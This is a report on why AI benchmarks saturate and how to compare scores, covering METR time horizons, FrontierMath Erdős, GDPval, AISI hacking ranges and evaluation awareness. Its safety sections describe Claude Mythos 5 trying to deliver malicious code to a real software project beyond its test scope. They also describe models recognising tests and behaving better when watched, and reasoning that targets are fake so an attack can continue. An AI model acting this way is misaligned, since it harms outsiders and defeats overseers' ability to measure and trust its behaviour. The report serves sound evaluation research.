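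Because owners have an interest in keeping a well-known test in use, they should also set the retirement rule in advance, as GSM1k's designers did. A rule that retired a test once three leading models reached 95% would have kept Tier 4 in use in September, when only Astra had passed that mark. That seems reasonable for people choosing between Astra and Opus 5, but not for anyone trying to measure the models that come after Astra. An owner can serve both groups by no longer citing the test in claims about the best models while continuing to run it on weaker and cheaper ones.

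## What can be tested once models solve the hardest questions experts write?

People who write exam questions normally have to know the answers, which limits how hard the questions can be. GPT-6 Astra came close to this limit in September 2026, when it solved 40 of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Designers can still set tasks that would take a skilled person days, problems that nobody has solved, and professional work that has no single right answer. All of these cost more to run or score than an exam.

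### How METR measures task length

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

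Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without a successful human attempt, METR usually relies on an expert's or researcher's estimate.

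The model then attempts each task about six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to each task from a large family, so 20 tasks from one family count for about as much as four or five unrelated ones.

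For example, if h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding on a two-hour task and a 25% chance on a six-hour task. On a 30-minute task it has an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

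### Two renewals in a year

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, using 170 tasks. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which left 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* explains that the faulty tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 and estimated the others.

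The additional long tasks made estimates for strong models more precise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed from 1.8–21 hours to 2.8–12 hours.

METR's re-estimates with new tasks also changed the apparent speed of progress. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 to 3.6 hours, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Among models released since 2023, the doubling time for horizons fell from 165 to 131 days. Both trends use mostly the same models, and METR attributes the changes in their horizons mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

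The new tasks soon became too easy. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally and attributes the wide interval to near-saturation of the tasks. In May, the interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, so there was little data to distinguish a 25-hour horizon from a 50-hour one.

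In November, METR published results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On the January tasks, the doubling time was 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. The new figure is between the two, so on its own it isn't evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down.

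### Why longer tasks are harder to build

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times as long in a year. A 27-hour horizon would become 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR would need even longer tasks to test such a model properly, and somebody would have to pay several skilled people to spend months on each one.

Timing people was already laborious when tasks took hours. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, collecting even an incomplete set of human times for the original tasks took several researcher-years. Testing one new model then takes METR at least one to two weeks, because METR's software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review possible cheating.

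Many long tasks also produce results that a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But somebody at METR has to read and judge work like a proposed evaluation, and different readers might disagree.

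### How much the choice of curve matters

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depends a lot on how METR analyses the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tries several alternatives:

| Analysis | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for all models | about 8 hours |
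| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only private tasks | 7.2 hours |

The second row is surprising because giving the model credit for more tasks lowers its horizon. The standard curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task. When Opus 4.6 fails a few of these tasks, the fitted curve flattens to account for them and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Giving the model credit for those tasks lets the curve be steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter length.

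For the same reason, the standard method can understate the 80% horizon. It gave only about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, while reasonable alternatives gave up to twice that. A curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate of about 8 hours.

Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which flattened the curves. Correcting this reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

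Errors in task lengths tend to make the strongest models look better, because some of the tasks listed as longest are probably overestimates. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR is very unsure how large the correction should be and can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

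The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. That could indicate contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on these tasks, and METR found no memorised material in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this kind of optimisation work. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

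All the estimates in the table are within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### What critics make of the horizons

Errors in the human task times affect the horizons more than their rate of growth. If people really needed only half as long for every task, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since METR averages only the successful times. But the January renewal shows that the doubling time is more sensitive to the choice of tasks.

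Tenfold increases in the horizon also don't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore take a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Much of the rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour was within this 2-to-30-minute range, so it probably required less progress than a 17-fold increase suggests. Above 30 minutes, METR's assumption roughly holds, which makes the recent doublings easier to interpret.

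*How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, even by accident. METR's check on private tasks partly answers this objection, since leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. But a developer that trained on the published topics would do better on the private tasks too.

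*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite complaint, that holding models to a fixed 50% success rate may be unfair because people also fail many long tasks. The post measures the length of the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR tested. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. METR has given little weight to the human failure rates because its participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If many of them gave up for that reason, the models would seem to overtake people too early.

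The most serious criticism is about what people conclude from the horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that posts sharing the graph often suggest AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such expectations with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, METR-style horizons extrapolated from a general capability index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

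METR warns against this reading. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, whereas most jobs involve working with other people toward results that a program can't score. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire who doesn't know the project, and it expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. In an earlier study, METR found that models did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that a forecaster can't treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary office work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, particularly as the comparison uses extrapolated horizons.

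### Problems that nobody has solved

Paul Erdős, a leading twentieth-century mathematician, was famous for posing questions. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects them. From the 652 that were open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the resulting benchmark.

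One of the conjectures concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra has since disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

These conjectures had no answer key, so models have to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. They can prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false one is still a fair task. The checker also compares the statement and all the definitions behind it with Epoch AI's copy, because otherwise a model could redefine a term and make the conjecture trivial.

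Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. A lead of two items would normally be weak evidence, but this one is more convincing because Astra solved both conjectures again in every further attempt Epoch AI gave it, with different budgets and settings. Counting the benchmark run, it solved one conjecture in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. The other models had only one attempt at each.

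The score also depends on the budget. In the extra attempts, Astra solved three more conjectures, including the one from 1931, but each of these solutions cost more than $300. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean. A model can find a correct argument and still fail to formalize it, especially if the argument relies on a standard result missing from Lean's library. The model then has to prove that result too.

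Some open problems can be solved without a proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a sister benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, whose solutions a program can check directly. For example, a model might have to find a graph with some unusual property. But such a graph may not exist, and Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10 to 40% of the problems are unsolvable for reasons like this. The format also wouldn't suit most research problems, which ask for a general proof.

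### How solutions use up the test

Publishing a solution to an Erdős conjecture makes the conjecture useless for testing later models, because they may learn the solution in training. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The models Epoch AI had tested by then had no training data from after June, so their scores were still valid.

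For later models, Epoch AI can drop the 17 solved conjectures and compare every model on the remaining 51. However, the 17 include both conjectures that Astra solved in the benchmark run, so Astra's score would fall to zero, the same as the other four models'. The remaining conjectures are probably harder, since nobody has solved them yet, so a new model could be much better than Astra and still score zero.

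The First Proof project avoids some of these problems by using research questions that mathematicians have already solved but not published. Every question is therefore solvable, and its authors know roughly how hard it is. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, organisers ran four AI systems on ten questions, and for seven of them, at least one answer received a passing grade.

In First Proof, the models wrote ordinary mathematical prose, so their arguments didn't have to be translated into Lean. Thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. They considered novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions as a journal would. This process assesses more than Lean, which checks only correctness, but it is more subjective, and referees must repeat it for every new system. First Proof also needs a steady supply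 of unpublished results, because its questions are no longer secret once the solutions are released.

### Professional work and the people who grade it

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses professional judgement to grade work that has no proof for a program to check, such as a legal brief or a sales forecast. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. A grader from the same occupation compares a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

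In the first results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December.

Graders often disagree, which makes high scores hard to interpret. On GDPval, two human graders agreed about 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Suppose there are no ties, one piece of work is always truly better, and each grader independently picks it with probability q. Two graders then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 71% when q is about 82%. A model whose work was better every time would therefore win only about 82% of comparisons. The real ceiling is probably higher, because graders should agree more often when one piece of work is much better. Some disagreements may also be matters of taste, with no right answer.

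Each comparison takes a professional more than an hour on average, so grading one model on the 220 published tasks takes over 220 hours. OpenAI also built a much cheaper automated grader, which agreed with people about 66% of the time. But like any judge model, it may become less trustworthy as the work it grades improves.

A model can do well in such comparisons and still not be good enough to employ. A consultant who writes nine excellent reports and invents the figures in the tenth might win 90% of comparisons but lose the client. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the top two on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. One organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but an employer could learn more from a similar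 trial on its own work than from an average over 44 occupations.

Testers can also measure how much a model helps the people who use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a program that trains a model. Participants had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and the result may not apply to other work. But testers could reuse the same task for several generations of models, as long as the program can still be made faster.

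### Choosing between the approaches

The three approaches differ in how much of the cost a tester has to pay again for each new model:

| | METR's timed tasks | FrontierMath Erdős | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Paying people to do long tasks, mostly before testing starts | About $20,000 of computing per model | Over an hour of a professional's time per comparison |
| Speed | At least one to two weeks per model | Up to 72 hours per problem, with many running at once | Limited by the number of available graders |
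| Checking | Mostly automatic, with human review for cheating | Automatic and conclusive, if the Lean statement is right | Graders often disagree |
| Claim a good result supports | The model can do self-contained technical tasks of about this length | The model can solve important open problems within this budget | Professionals often like the model's work at least as much as an expert's |

Successes on FrontierMath Erdős are the most certain, but they are so rare that the benchmark can't separate most models. METR's tasks are better for tracking progress across generations, provided METR can keep building longer ones. GDPval covers the widest range of jobs, and its graders can still compare two models after both have overtaken the human experts.

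## Why do tests of safe behaviour go out of date differently?

METR's timed tasks, FrontierMath Erdős and GDPval all measure what a model can do. Safety testers need to know whether a model can do things such as break into computer networks, but they also want to know what it tends to do when it has a choice, because a model that can cause harm may still be safe if it tends not to.

Low scores are reassuring both on tests of dangerous capability and on tests of a model's tendency to misbehave. Capability scores rise as models improve, so it is clear when they are no longer reassuring. But the rate of misbehaviour on a tendency test can stay low, or even fall, because models have learned to recognise the test.

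### When failing a test no longer shows inability

If a model fails to break into a simulated network that is much easier to attack than a real company's, its developer can argue that the model couldn't attack a real company either, whatever users ask it to do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, published a template for such "inability" arguments in November 2024.

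The argument holds only with good elicitation and enough attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. The argument also applies only to the amount of computing the testers allowed, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits changes how capable models appear.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack on the network has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. Counting steps gave some warning that it was becoming harder to argue that models are safe because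 they can't carry out such attacks, which a pass-or-fail score would not have given.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

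AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run. Shanklin (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

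Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. These successes therefore don't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. But a developer who wants to argue that the model is incapable needs it to fail, and it no longer fails on Zero Energy. So the test can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could attack a well-defended company.

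OpenAI reached a similar position before releasing GPT-6 Astra. After preliminary tests, it wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking. This level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

A tester can look for a harder task that the model still fails. In a test of attacks on real software and hardware in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. It solved none of the Elite challenges, which still supports a narrow claim about what the model cannot do. However, the labels may not match what models find difficult. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose slightly from 14% on Easy to 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. It is therefore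 hard to say how far beyond Astra the Elite challenges are.

Otherwise the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent misuse. OpenAI reports refusal rates, which describe what a model tends to do. In a set of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Models that recognise a test

A typical test of tendency gives a model a task and a chance to misbehave, then measures how often it does. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual, just as learner drivers check their mirrors more when an examiner is in the car.

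In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. By October 2025, some models were bringing up testing without being asked. In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

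The best evidence on how this affects results comes from an accident. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its safeguards turned off. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations.

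In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how common this behaviour was by testing eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, as a share of runs, and the main reason it wrote down in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
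|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an obstacle blocked it, so its score partly reflects inability, and a more capable model with the same tendencies could score much higher. This may partly explain why the rate rose to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached the limit on how much text it could process before the test ended.

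Claude models released after Mythos 5 misbehaved much less, but they also wrote much more often that the task might be a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs, but when the testers asked it afterwards what the task was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they "cannot confidently attribute" the fall in misbehaviour to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement with Anthropic over whether training or awareness made the newer models behave better. That slightly overstates AISI's position, which is only that its data can't settle the matter.

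### How awareness can lower the measured rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, the measured rate is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%

Now suppose the next generation has exactly the same two tendencies but suspects a test in 80% of runs. The measured rate is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

Misbehaviour seems to have fallen by more than two-thirds, although the new model would behave no better in real use. But a real improvement could produce the same figure. If the share of runs in which the model suspected a test had stayed at 10%, and the misbehaviour rate in the other runs had fallen from 20% to 6%, the measured rate would also be 5.6%.

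Test awareness can also hide a decline in safety. If the share of runs showing test awareness rose from 10% to 50% while the measured rate of unsafe behaviour stayed at 18.2%, the rate in the remaining runs would have risen from 20% to 34.4%.

By the same arithmetic, awareness is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5 behaves better when it suspects a test, it must misbehave in at least 60% of the runs in which it doesn't. For Mythos 5.1 to have the same tendencies and score 0.3%, it would have to suspect a test in at least 99.5% of runs. Its score comes from a single case in 300 runs, so the true rate could be nearly 2%, but even then it would have to suspect a test in about 97% of runs. That is possible, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but some real improvement on this kind of task seems more likely.

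Testers could separate the explanations by recording whether the model suspected a test in each run and publishing the misbehaviour rates with and without suspicion. In the example, both generations would misbehave in 20% of the runs without suspicion and 2% of the runs with it, so testers would conclude that only awareness had changed. This method needs enough runs without suspicion. If the model suspected a test in 80% of 300 runs, only 60 would be left, but a model that misbehaves 20% of the time when it suspects nothing would still do so in about 12 of them, so finding no misbehaviour would be strong evidence of improvement.

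Splitting the runs this way can mislead if the scenarios that arouse suspicion are also the most tempting ones. Testers can avoid this problem by running each scenario in two versions that differ only in whether they include a clue that it is a test, then comparing how often the model misbehaves in each.

### Models that think nothing is real

A model can also suspect that the people and computers in a scenario are fake, which may have the opposite effect. Someone who would never shoot a real person may shoot characters in a video game. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore treat this "simulation awareness" separately, because it could make a test overstate misbehaviour.

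This was most common in GPT-6 Astra, whose output described the tool responses as fabricated in 89% of runs. The responses were fabricated, so the model's 32% rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Its attacks still went beyond its instructions, which a user would want it to follow even in a simulation.

In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI got the opposite result from its own test, which it based on a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so both results could be correct, but neither is a good measure of a general tendency to stay within limits. It would help to know how often each model thought each test was fake.

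Awareness seems to be rising in OpenAI's models. Forkast reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs of it in that model.

### More realistic scenarios

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI's simulations were fairly convincing to most models. All eight except GPT-6 Astra described the internet services they were using as real more often than as simulated.

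Small clues can show a model that it is being tested, and better models find more of them. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sealed-off test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave models open internet access during testing to find out what they could do, which is how Mythos 5 could reach real people. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

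A model might think that even a perfectly realistic test is fake. Mythos 5 sometimes cited files dated 2026 as evidence that its environment was fake, although the year was 2026. All its faulty arguments of this kind supported the conclusion that the person it was targeting wasn't real, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model wrote that nothing was real, because it might write the same thing in real use.

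### Replays of real incidents

Testers can also start from a situation in which a model has already misbehaved. Järviniemi and colleagues summarized the record of the July incident up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test, then let models continue from there. Another program simulated the responses from the internet.

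Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. In separate runs, the team stopped and asked the models whether attacking would harm a real person. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered yes.

Those six included Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which had misbehaved in at most 1% of runs in the 100 simulated challenges. In the replay, the attack was already under way when they took over, and they may be more likely to continue an attack than to start one. A tester who used only the simulated challenges would have missed this behaviour.

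However, a replay is a narrow test. It puts every model halfway through a plan that Mythos 5 made, and a model's behaviour in one incident is weak evidence of how it would behave in different situations. Once details of the incident are public, they can also enter training data, or a developer can train its models to behave well in that situation. This replay was already failing for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, which thought the scenario was simulated so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main replay results.

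### Tests built from deployment data

Developers have records of what people ask their models to do. A test made from these requests doesn't need an invented scenario, so it should contain fewer clues that it is a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from real use.

Models do seem rarely to suspect that real work is a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use of its models. This is only roughly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 89% in AISI's test, because the two organisations may have counted different things. Even 0.76% is not negligible, since at that rate a model would mistake real work for a simulation about 760 times in 100,000 tasks.

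The main weakness of deployment data is that it contains little serious misbehaviour. If a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 ordinary tasks, a tester needs about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Choosing challenging requests reduces this number, but then the test no longer measures how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Old requests also reflect what people trusted earlier models to do, and may include few of the long, unsupervised jobs that people give to new ones.

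Long tasks also make realism a problem again. A chat request can be replayed exactly, but if a new model runs a different command from the old one during a long task, somebody has to simulate the computer's response. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the requests are private.

### Measuring awareness inside the model

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity as well as in its writing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal signals were connected to a specific choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with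 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This method could detect awareness that a model never writes down, such as the kind Mythos 5 revealed only when asked. But like other uses of interpretability, it needs validation and access to the model's weights.

cheema's main objection is that Anthropic says little about what the awareness did. A score of 6 means that it influenced some choice, but the model might have behaved just as well without it. In terms of the worked example, Anthropic has estimated something like the share of suspicious runs, but a reader also needs the rates of misbehaviour with and without suspicion.

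If those two rates are equal, the test stays valid however easily the model recognises it. cheema calls this property "evaluation invariance". In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, checked for invariance with the kind of experiment described above. The scenario offered the model an obvious chance to cheat, and half of the comparison added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For its successor, Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

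peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used only one scenario for this comparison, and the line may have reminded the model to behave as well as telling it about the test. But a drop from 34% to 7% is hard to reconcile with invariance. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its very low rates in most of peralice's purpose-built scenarios may not carry over to normal work.

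The result for Fable 5.1 is good evidence that telling the model about a test didn't stop it cheating. It is weaker evidence that the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, because the chance to cheat was so obvious that it may have suspected one even without the extra line. If so, both versions measured how it behaves when it suspects a test. Finding out how it behaves otherwise would take a scenario that it believed was real.

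## How can scores be compared across benchmark versions and model generations?

On 7 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.4 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, a page that copies the scores. On 16 June its score was 56. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had released version 4.1 of the index, with some different tests and new weights, not because the model had got worse. Comparing the new 56 with the 57.3 that the older Claude Opus 4.7 scored on the previous version would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's models were getting worse.

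Subtracting a fixed number from the old scores doesn't solve the problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced new scores for six models on MEO Advisors' list, and some of them fell twice as far as others:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | 11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 10.7 |
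| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 7.5 |

Subtracting the average drop of 8.6 points from every old score would put Opus 4.8 about 3 points too low and MiMo-V2.5-Pro about 3 points too high.

Running the old models on the new version would be better, but this is often impossible. Developers withdraw old models, and a hosted model that is still available may have changed without notice. Developers also withdraw models used as judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records that the company had to replace two judges during version 4.0 because Google was retiring them. In one older test, a language model plays a phone company's customer. Artificial Analysis chose a Qwen model with downloadable weights for this role so that the same version would stay available.

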